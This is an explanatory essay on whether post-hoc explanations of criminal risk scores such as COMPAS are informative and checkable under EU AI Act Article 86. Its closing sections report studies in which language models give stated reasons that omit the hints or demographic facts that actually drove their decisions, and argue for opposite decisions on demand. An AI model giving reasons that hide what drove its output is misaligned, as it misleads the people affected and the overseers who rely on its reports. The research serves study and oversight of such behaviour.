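| Gradient | Smooth models in general | Smooth models whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth, smooth models | Trees with a depth limit |
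| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest | | Trees of unlimited depth, smooth models |

A tree's depth is the maximum number of questions in a row that it can apply to one person. With no limit on depth, a tree can put every individual in a separate compartment. Whatever SHAP credits a woman receives, somebody could build a tree that produces those same credits for her and any results at all for any list of other people. More explanations do not solve this, because the proof covers any finite number of them. A tree limited to three questions in a row has at most eight compartments. Matching her explanation restricts what some of them can contain, which leaves less freedom in the rest of the tree.

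An ordinary counterfactual shows the label for one altered version of a person's file, and a complex model could give a different label to an almost identical file. The closest counterfactual avoids this problem because it is the smallest change that would alter the person's label, so every file that differs from theirs by less than that has the same label as theirs.

The two-input example shows how a limit on complexity helps. If the woman knew that her model added points for each factor, she could work out how much an arrest counts. When half of people have a factor, its SHAP credit is half its points, so an arrest must be worth 0.3. Removing it would lower her score from 0.8 to 0.5, and she would know that correcting the record was not enough. The numbers become useful once she knows how the model combines factors, but Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't mention this information, and an agency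 could easily leave it out.

The negative results of Günther and colleagues concern whether the recipient can rule out a pattern with certainty. They leave for later research whether she could call it unlikely. Their proofs also assume inputs that can take any value on a continuous scale, whereas a criminal record consists largely of small counts and yes/no answers. For models with two yes/no inputs, SHAP is informative by their definition, because it rules out some models, such as one that gives 0.8 to anyone with either factor. But it does not rule out the model she most needs to exclude. The researchers call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

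### Does an input matter, and in which direction?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied narrower questions, closer to what a defendant would ask. Would a small change in this input change the result? Would raising the input raise the result or lower it? They examined methods whose credits add up to the gap between the result and the baseline, and which treat each input separately when the inputs do not interact. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is common for images.

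They proved that for any moderately flexible type of model, including ordinary neural networks, such credits can be no better than guessing. Suppose a rule based on SHAP credits correctly detects that an input matters at least 70% of the time for every model in which it does. Then for some models in which the input does not matter, the rule will raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time. Flipping a coin weighted to come up heads 70% of the time would do as well. They proved this by building pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the person even though the input receives the same credit in both, much like Models A and B. We therefore cannot conclude from a positive credit that raising the input raises the risk, or from a credit of zero that the model ignores the input.

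To test whether the worst-case proof matters for real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time to see how each network's output changed, then checked whether the explanations would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradient methods were sometimes much better on the tables, probably because those networks had learned fairly simple patterns, but on images every method was close to guessing.

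The tables covered wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacteria and shellfish, and none held criminal records. The results are therefore a warning about SHAP, but they don't measure how it would perform in court.

The researchers recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model enough times to answer it. In their example, finding out whether a model reacted to small changes in any of ten inputs took roughly 20,000 runs, provided its output could not change too fast as the inputs changed. The test caught more than 90% of the models that did react and raised no false alarms. The woman with the false arrest has a much easier question, which one run without the arrest would answer for Model A, Model B or any other model.

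### When the methods disagree

An agency that has to explain a score must choose a method, and the choice can change the explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this partly on COMPAS data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained several models to reproduce COMPAS's high or low label from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, including age, sex, race and number of prior crimes. They then explained the models' results with LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods.

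For the neural network, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked near the top tended to rank near the bottom with the other. A defendant could be told that her record mattered most, or hardly at all, depending on which software the agency had bought. Disagreement was usually at least as bad for the neural network as for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. It was also worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. Some pairs of methods agreed closely throughout, and on images LIME and SHAP agreed well when the inputs were patches of the picture instead of single pixels.

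Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate exercise, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS model and asked how they decided between them. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

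Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. SHAP compares a person with the average, while LIME describes how the model treats cases similar to hers, so +0.15 and +0.7 can both be correct for Model B. But the sheet a defendant receives is unlikely to explain this difference, and she will probably take whichever number she sees as the importance of her arrest. Agreement would not prove much either, since two methods could miss the same thing.

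### How COMPAS uses age and race

Outsiders who tried to work out what COMPAS does have disagreed, which shows how hard it is to describe a secret model from its results. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. They compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who was Black and 18, had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who was white and 41, had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

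As part of its evidence, ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The reporters also wanted to know whether race made a difference to the scores of people who were otherwise alike. Unlike the error rates, the answer depended on the scoring formula, which they did not have, so they approximated it.

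ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score, using race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Like LIME, this approximates an unknown formula with a simple one, although it covers all the defendants at once. The fitted formula gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score to a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. For a Black man with the same details, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica reported the 45% as the effect of race after allowing for the other factors. The corresponding figure for the violence score was 77%.

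Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that ProPublica misdescribed how Northpointe's risk score depends on age, and therefore how it depends on race. To isolate the effect of age, they looked for people with no known criminal history who were first arrested at their current age. Such people should have the lowest possible score for their age. Northpointe's published formula multiplies age by a fixed weight, so these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a bent one. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year of age lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

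ProPublica had sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the estimated curve, a 25-year-old man has a raw score 0.82 higher than an otherwise identical 45-year-old, but the regression treats them as the same age. The curve falls by only 0.06 between 24 and 25, which the regression puts in different bands. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white defendants. If they were also younger within each band, the regression would have counted some of the effect of age as an effect of race. Age could also account for much of the contrast between Borden and Prater, who were 23 years apart.

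Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict what remained of the score, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly, reducing the typical error in their best model for the general score from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

The critics' 2018 preprint also contained an error. It said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's own table shows three age bands. The 2020 version says only that ProPublica assumed "a specific form for age", which is accurate. The objection still holds, because three flat bands do not fit a sloping curve well either. But showing that the bands are too crude does not establish how much of the 45% would disappear with a better treatment of age.

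Their own reconstruction is also an approximation from outside. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers can confirm their hypotheses. "Does not necessarily depend on race" means that a formula without race fits the scores almost as well as one with it, not that COMPAS uses such a formula. Likewise, the 2016 regression fit the scores well with race in the formula, but that does not show that COMPAS uses race or a proxy for it.

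Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. Its rebuttal relied on a different idea of fairness, that a given score should mean about the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's race. ProPublica's figures come fairly close to that standard: among people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This responds to the charge of bias, but it does not settle what is in the formula. The scores also do not seem to change with age in the straight line that Northpointe's description of the formula implies. Rudin and colleagues allow that the software might use age as documented and still produce a curve in practice, but they think the documentation could then mislead. A maker's account of its own model can therefore also be wrong, and most readers would have little reason to doubt it.

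ProPublica's error rates do not depend on any of this. Rudin and colleagues object to them on other grounds, pointing out that a model based only on age would look as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure. Both sides can agree on the numbers while disagreeing about what counts as unfair.

### Proxies

If COMPAS does not use race as an input, an explanation would never mention race, however strongly the other inputs acted as proxies for it. Feature attribution divides credit among the inputs but does not show what they stand for. One COMPAS question is how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. An explanation might label this "employment", which sounds reasonable, but Rudin and colleagues regard the question as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

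A proxy for race can remain invisible in every individual explanation. In a hypothetical city, half the people live in the north and half in the south, and half are Black and half white. Living in the north adds 0.2 to a person's risk score, so SHAP assigns district a contribution of +0.1 for northerners and −0.1 for southerners. If 80% of Black residents but only 20% of white residents live in the north, the average contribution is +0.06 for Black residents and −0.06 for white residents. The tool therefore adds 0.12 more to the average Black resident's score, even though it has no information about race. A Black resident of the north and a white neighbour both see "district: +0.1". The difference appears only when somebody compares many people's results by race.

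The model's designers might argue, perhaps correctly, that the district is a real predictor of crime, but the example shows that an individual explanation gives a defendant no way to raise the question. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, reach a similar conclusion about EU discrimination law. They consider post-hoc methods useful in many cases but argue that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions.

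Proxies also make the credits less stable. When two inputs rise and fall together, a model can rely on either one and make almost the same predictions, and chance during training may determine which one it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) illustrates this with a lending model whose inputs include income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 training runs, changing only the random starting point, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The paper proves that when inputs overlap like this, no ranking can at once match the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in a definite order. Averaging over many models gives a stable answer but leaves the overlapping inputs tied. If an agency retrained its model every year, a defendant's "main reason" could switch from her district to her arrests while her score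 barely moved.

Overlap also affects SHAP because the usual version fills in blank entries with values from other people, without checking that the values make sense together. COMPAS, for example, uses both current age and age at first arrest, so SHAP might combine a defendant's real age of 20 with somebody else's first arrest at 35 and run the model on a person who cannot exist. The model never had to be accurate for such people, but its outputs for them still affect the credits. Günther and colleagues show that in an extreme case, where two inputs are always equal, these impossible combinations can make SHAP completely uninformative about real people. The combinations also let a dishonest developer hide a model's behaviour.

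### What the methods are good for

Post-hoc explanations are safest when developers use them, because developers can test an explanation by retraining the model and lose only an afternoon if it is wrong. Günther and colleagues accept this use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, also accepts it, but otherwise calls for the field to give up on post-hoc explanations of complex models.

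Afroogh and colleagues argue that such explanations face a paradox. If the simpler account matched the model completely, people could read it instead of the model, which would no longer be a black box. They conclude that any explanation of a real black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument holds for an account meant to replace the whole model, but not for every explanation. "Without the arrest, the result would have been 0.1" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands, because it describes a single run.

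SHAP or LIME could suggest entries for a defendant to test in this way, and the next run would show whether a suggestion was wrong. The danger comes when these suggestions are presented as the official reason for the score and nobody tests them.

Post-hoc methods also work much better on some models than on others, and explaining a simple model that is merely secret is technically easy. If a model only adds up a separate contribution from each input, SHAP recovers those contributions exactly, apart from a fixed shift for the average. Northpointe describes the COMPAS violence scale as a sum of this kind, so the company could give each defendant an accurate breakdown of the raw score without publishing the weights. It might object to that as well, because a lawyer who collected a few breakdowns along with the matching files could soon work out the weights.

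For models more complex than these simple sums but simpler than a large neural network, what the recipient can conclude from an explanation depends largely on what else she knows about the model. If the agency promised that the model was a decision tree with at most four questions in a row, or that one arrest could never move a score by more than a tenth, she could draw conclusions that the explanation alone does not support. But she would have to trust the agency unless somebody independent could inspect the model.

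## Can anyone check that an explanation given to comply with the law is true?

An outsider can check some statements about a model, such as whether a person's label would have been different without an arrest, but only by running the model. A person who has only a letter about her score cannot do this, so she has to trust the organisation that wrote it, which usually has an interest in what she concludes.

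### Why the explainer may prefer a harmless answer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan gains nothing by giving the customer evidence of discrimination. Most legal demands for explanations arise in adversarial settings, and the paper's examples include bail and sentencing.

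The burglary tool from the discussion of European law shows how this could work in policing. Suppose a company sells a police force the tool with software that explains its scores. If the software gave people's postcodes as a reason for their scores, the company could lose contracts and the force could face discrimination claims. Giving past convictions as a reason would cause much less trouble. Bordt and colleagues treat the builder and the user of a system as one party because their interests usually align. A police force might be a partial exception, since it has reason to find out before buying whether a product is defective, and could insist on testing rights in the contract. But once it has used the tool on thousands of people, it too is better off if nobody finds a fault.

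Nobody has to lie for the explanations to come out harmless, because the organisation makes several choices that affect them:

- **The method.** Different methods can disagree about the same result, as Krishna and colleagues found.
- **The settings.** Even a single method can offer many answers. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.
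- **The model.** On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently depending on the model.
- **The reference group.** In a constructed example, changing the group that SHAP used for comparison moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

An organisation can defend many of these choices on technical grounds, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not prescribe any of them. Bordt and colleagues add that a complex model has no single true reason for a result, so an examiner cannot object that the organisation picked the wrong one. Narrower statements can still be true or false, but the force can choose which true ones to make. It could tell a woman that her label would have been different at age 25 without mentioning that a different postcode would also have changed it. Researchers have also shown that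 a dishonest organisation can produce innocent-looking explanations for a biased model.

The force might be honest in order to protect its reputation. Bordt and colleagues point out that an explanation builds trust only if the person giving it expects to deal with the recipient again, and so has something to lose by misleading them. A defendant may get only one letter, but a police force deals with the same judges and defence lawyers for years. False letters could therefore damage its reputation, provided that somebody can find out they are false.

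### What outsiders can learn without the model

A person given a single explanation has nothing to compare it with. Very different models can give her the same score and the same explanation, as Models A and B did. Günther and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if the organisation has the best intentions.

Defence lawyers could pool their clients' letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much this would help. Their auditor sees the facts of many cases, the model's results and the explanations, but cannot run the model. They treat an explanation as a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within some region R around the person. For example, the rule might be that people under 25 with two or more arrests are high risk. The rule's error is the share of people in the region for whom it gives a different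 result from the model:

L = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R )

To estimate this error, the auditor needs cases from inside the region the rule covers. If that region contains a share λ of the population, the total number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. For example, if the rule covers one person in 1,000 and the lawyers want to check how often it holds among 100 such people, they would need about 100,000 cases.

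With more inputs, the regions can become far smaller. For one constructed example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that any explanation based on a simple weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or has a region that covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

They conclude that for complex models with many inputs, groups of users can never verify the explanations this way, even if a campaign organisation coordinates them. An independent auditor would need more access to the model. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper, supports this result. The theory does not cover SHAP, which doesn't describe a region, and it assumes that at least one input varies continuously. Lawyers might therefore be able to check explanations of a tool that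 has a handful of yes/no inputs. Even then, a low error would not prove the organisation honest, since an explanation can match the model nearby and mislead in some other way.

How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. In one task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors given only the final yes/no results scored about 0.50 at detecting these false answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however much data or computing power they had. Adding access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to about 0.69.

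In another task, the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Data and computing power mattered most, and access to the model's internals helped little. A regulator may therefore be able to measure racial disparities without that access, but it still has to know that the model's answers are genuine. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that an audit is easier to manipulate if the organisation knows all the test queries before answering, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol to stop organisations tailoring their answers to the test. Both of Goyal and colleagues' tasks used small models and synthetic data with only about five inputs, so the figures do not apply to police software. The failure with yes/no results is more likely to apply to other systems, because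 a false "high risk" result looks exactly like a true one.

### Asking for the same explanation twice

A regulator with legal powers can demand more than a group of lawyers can. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, a test of an explanation is worth little unless the explanation could fail it and the test is independent of whatever produced the explanation.

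The easiest test is to submit the same file twice and see whether the explanation changes. LIME can fail this test because it generates altered copies of the file at random. A failure matters, since a defendant should not get a different main reason when the same file is run again. But passing is very weak evidence that the explanation is true. A police force that told everyone "your criminal history was the main factor" would pass every time, whatever its model used.

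A harder version of the test changes the model instead and checks that the explanation changes too. Some explanation methods give the same output after researchers randomise the model's weights, so those methods cannot be describing the model. Looking at explanations is a poor substitute for this test. Bordt and colleagues trained two models of the same type on a breast cancer dataset, one with the real labels and one with random labels. The first was right 96% of the time, but the SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

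### Changing the input and counting the flips

A better test uses the explanation to predict what the model will do. Suppose a force has told 500 people that their prior arrests were decisive, meaning that they would not have been labelled high risk without them. A regulator sets prior arrests to zero in all 500 files and runs the model again. For comparison, it does the same with 500 other high-risk people whose explanations did not call arrests decisive. These are invented results:

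| Explanation | Label changes | Label stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests called decisive | 410 | 90 | 500 |
| Arrests not called decisive | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The statement was true for 82% of the first group and false for the other 90 people. In the second group, the force had failed to tell 60 people about a factor that decided their label. The comparison matters because if 410 labels had changed in that group too, the statement would have been no evidence that arrests decided a person's label.

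If the pass mark were 80%, this force would pass and 90 people would be left with a false reason. A stricter rule would add little work, because checking one statement takes one extra run. The force could test every explanation before sending it, and the regulator could use its sample to check whether the force had done so.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test of systems that use language models to review possible money laundering. The proposed changes flipped the result 41% of the time when the system only retrieved evidence and wrote an explanation, and 58% of the time when it also ran counterfactual checks. Building the test into a system can help a good deal, but the improved version still failed often.

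Even a perfect count would not prove that the explanations were complete. Changing the postcode might also have flipped the label in 300 of the 410 files. The force's statements about arrests would still be true, but those 300 people would have wanted to know about the postcode. The regulator therefore has to choose which inputs to test, including ones the force never mentions. It also has to keep the altered files realistic. If it removes a man's arrests, for instance, it also has to remove his age at first arrest. The count may depend on how it handles such entries.

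The test also works only for explanations that include a prediction. A SHAP value doesn't include one, so this rerun can't refute it. If lawmakers want explanations that a regulator can check this way, they would have to require statements such as "without this entry, the label would have been different".

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the organisation's explanations and test the model directly, using tests the examiner has designed. This is good advice when looking for discrimination, since the organisation has no reason to choose explanations that reveal it. Explanations may still save an auditor work. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they significantly reduced the number of queries an audit needed, though the paper left the case of incorrect explanations to later research. The stronger reason to check that explanations are true is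 that the defendant cannot run the model herself and will decide what to contest based on what the force told her.

### Keeping the model fixed

These reruns are useless if the regulator tests a different model from the one that scored the defendants. Companies update their software, so a force might not know which version produced a two-year-old score. A regulator could require the force to record the model version, the input data and the explanation settings with every score, and to keep each old version in working order.

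The regulator could also hold a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then run the stored model on the data from old court cases and check whether the results match the scores in the court files. A mismatch would show that the force had used another version or that someone had changed a record. Running its own copy also frees the regulator from depending on the developer's answers, which avoids the problem in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

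A matching record proves only that the model is the same one. The model could still be biased, and its explanations could be wrong in the same way every time. Full disclosure of the code and training data would let an examiner check that the organisation had used a standard method with sensible settings. But Bordt and colleagues note that the examiner still could not show that one reasonable set of choices was the correct one. They also note that examining a large system takes staff and money that a regulator may not have.

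### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

A defence lawyer usually has no copy of the model, because the company keeps it secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that lets an outsider check a LIME explanation anyway. It works as follows:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It commits to a secret random number in the same way.
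2. The lawyer submits a file and another random number. The software combines the two numbers to generate LIME's altered copies of the file, so the company cannot pick convenient ones.
3. The company returns the result, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical certificate that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, and it gives away nothing else about the weights.
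4. The lawyer's computer checks the certificate.

For standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. But the models were far smaller than a facial recognition network. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the largest dataset had 23 inputs.

The certificate proves only that the company followed the stated procedure. LIME can describe a model poorly even when the software runs it correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company from training a biased model to produce innocuous explanations, and they suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that each training step used the committed data, and *ZKBoost* (2026) offers such a proof for XGBoost, a popular way of combining decision trees.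 But no such proof can show that the arrest records in the data were accurate, or that an officer entered the right person's file.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a way to compute the exact SHAP values of neural networks, with guaranteed bounds if the calculation stops early. An auditor could use it to check whether a company's approximate values are close to the exact ones, but exact values cannot distinguish Model A from Model B either.

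Cryptographic proofs make most sense for people the company will not trust with its model, such as defendants and their lawyers. A regulator that can inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality needs them less and can run the flip test, which comes closer to showing what a defendant wants to know.

### A ranking of explanation methods against the AI Act

Article 86 does not name an explanation method, and the technical standards that might guide the choice are late. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods against the Act's explanation duties. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only the inputs that mattered, whether it names all of them, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers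 revised every one using the published literature.

A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties got a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The team read Article 86 as requiring faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and averaged each method's scores on the three. SHAP's overall score is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80.

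| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The published ranking lists only the top three methods, so the totals for DiCE and LIME come from applying the study's formula to its ratings. These totals put LIME last among the methods eligible for Article 86. LIME got the lowest possible rating for both stability and resistance to manipulation, so *ExpProof* certifies the correct use of a method that this study rates very poorly. SHAP also came first for the duties towards deployers in Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for technical documentation under Article 11, with 0.76.

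Sovrano and colleagues warn that the ratings only compare the methods in the study with one another, and that a high total does not prove legal compliance. They based the ratings on published research and did not test the methods on a working system. The rankings did not change when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they report no such test for the 1-to-5 ratings, which matter more.

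SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness assumes exact values, and Models A and B make that score hard to accept even then. None of the seven properties is whether an outsider can check the explanation. A police force could adopt the top-ranked method, cite its score of 0.80 to a court, and still send people explanations that nobody outside the force can test.

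## Do a language model's stated reasons count as an explanation?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a court asked one to rate a defendant's risk, it could return a label and a paragraph of reasons. It would produce both by predicting text, so the reasons would not necessarily describe what led to the label. They would still read more like a judge's reasons than a list of SHAP credits does, and would easily pass as "clear and meaningful".

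### Where the justice system uses language models

The use of language models to write police reports is well documented. The American company Axon sells Draft One, a program that transcribes audio from an officer's body camera and turns it into a narrative for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of American police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). The evidence that such software saves time is mixed. The US Justice Department's COPS Office reported in January 2025 that many agencies using it said it saved hours of work. But the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, cited a randomised trial in one department in which officers with the software wrote reports no faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the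 digital rights group EFF.

In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers wrote as little as 10% of a report's narrative. Draft One made a serious error in an Australian test on a past case. It wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the recording said she had stated there were no threats. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, has emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*), and a Michigan prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

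These errors matter because when a defendant pleads guilty, as most do, the police report is often the main account of what happened. But someone can compare the report with the recording and, where California's *Penal Code section 13663* applies, a defence lawyer can also compare it with the first AI draft. According to EFF, when the state passed that law, Draft One kept no log of who had written what.

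If a language model summarised a probation file, an officer could likewise check each sentence against the file, but might not notice omissions. Checking is much harder when a model judges a person, because no recording exists of how it reached the judgement. Researchers have tried this use in experiments. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), a language model assessed the same defendant's risk of reoffending twice. In one answer, it treated age, race and sex as neutral, pointed to the lack of prior charges and concluded "low risk". In the other, it cited stereotypes about the defendant's demographic group and concluded "high risk". An agency that ran the model several times could keep whichever answer suited it.

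### Reasons for any result

A model can write its reasons before or after its answer, but reasons written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, and a model can usually justify whatever answer it is given. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify a decision about a person and then to justify the opposite decision about the same person. The cases included risk classifications in legal settings. Apart from four technical failures in 400 cases, every model returned a text for both decisions. A fluent justification is therefore very weak evidence of why a model chose its answer.

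Reasons written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer, because the model uses the words it has already written to predict the next ones. But the model also has the person's file, so a fact in the file can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns this into three conditions. The reasoning should be sufficient, meaning that it largely determines the answer. It should be complete, so that someone who has the reasoning would learn little more about the answer from the file. If a woman's postcode raised her rating but did not appear in the text, the reasoning would be incomplete. It should also be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

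*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations from unsound ones, which cite factors that made no difference. An explanation can be both, for instance if it cites arrests that didn't affect the output and omits the postcode that did.

### Changing one fact

The standard way to test for incomplete reasons is to change one fact and check both the answer and the explanation. In an invented example, a researcher copies 200 case files, changes only the neighbourhood in each copy, and has the model rate every file and give its reasons. The rating differs in 30 of the 200 pairs, and the reasons mention the neighbourhood in 3 of those 30.

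If the neighbourhood caused all 30 changes, it determined 15% of the ratings, and the model disclosed this in only 3 of those 30 pairs (10%). In the other 27, the defendant would get reasons that left out a decisive fact.

The researcher first has to rule out chance, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Running 200 pairs of identical files would show how often that happens. If the rating changed in 28 of those pairs too, the neighbourhood would probably have had little effect. Random changes should also favour each neighbourhood about equally often, so if 26 of the 30 changes were harsher on the same one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

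The researcher also has to define what counts as a mention, because a model that copies the address into a summary of the file has not given it as a reason. The neighbourhood may still have affected the model's judgement in the 170 pairs where the label did not change.

### What the experiments found

In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions designed to expose social stereotypes. According to Veldanda, when a stereotype drove a model's answer, the reasoning the model produced often justified the answer without mentioning the feature that had triggered the stereotype.

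Companies have since built reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that their stated reasoning is more faithful than that of other language models, though far from perfect.

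Few case files contain a planted hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to a risk assessment. Seven models from 2025 decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students, using between 1,336 and 2,500 files for each task. Another language model suggested facts that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing, and produced pairs of files that differed in one of them. The paper calls an influence hidden if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and was cited in the stated reasons in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

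They found hidden influences in all seven models. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. Someone who read only one of the two letters would have found nothing wrong with it.

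The method has some support: when the researchers deliberately gave a model hidden biases, it caught 85% of them. But it can find only influences that somebody thinks to test, and changing a name may also change what the text suggests about social class or other traits. None of the tasks involved criminal records, and newer models are more capable than all seven tested, so the percentages don't show what a court would see today.

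The test is also lenient, because any discussion of a fact as a possible factor counts as disclosure. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan cases its explanations called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That counts as disclosure even if the detail changed the decision. A police force could pass this test by having its software add a sentence about the neighbourhood to every explanation.

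Researchers can also check whether a model's stated reasons are sound. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small language models answer quiz questions and say what was missing from the profile of an option they rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When the complaint was correct, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. Larger models may do better. Checking complaints against the profile is still worth copying, since a lawyer doesn't need access to the model to see that "no fixed address" is false when the file contains an address.

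### When written reasoning is informative

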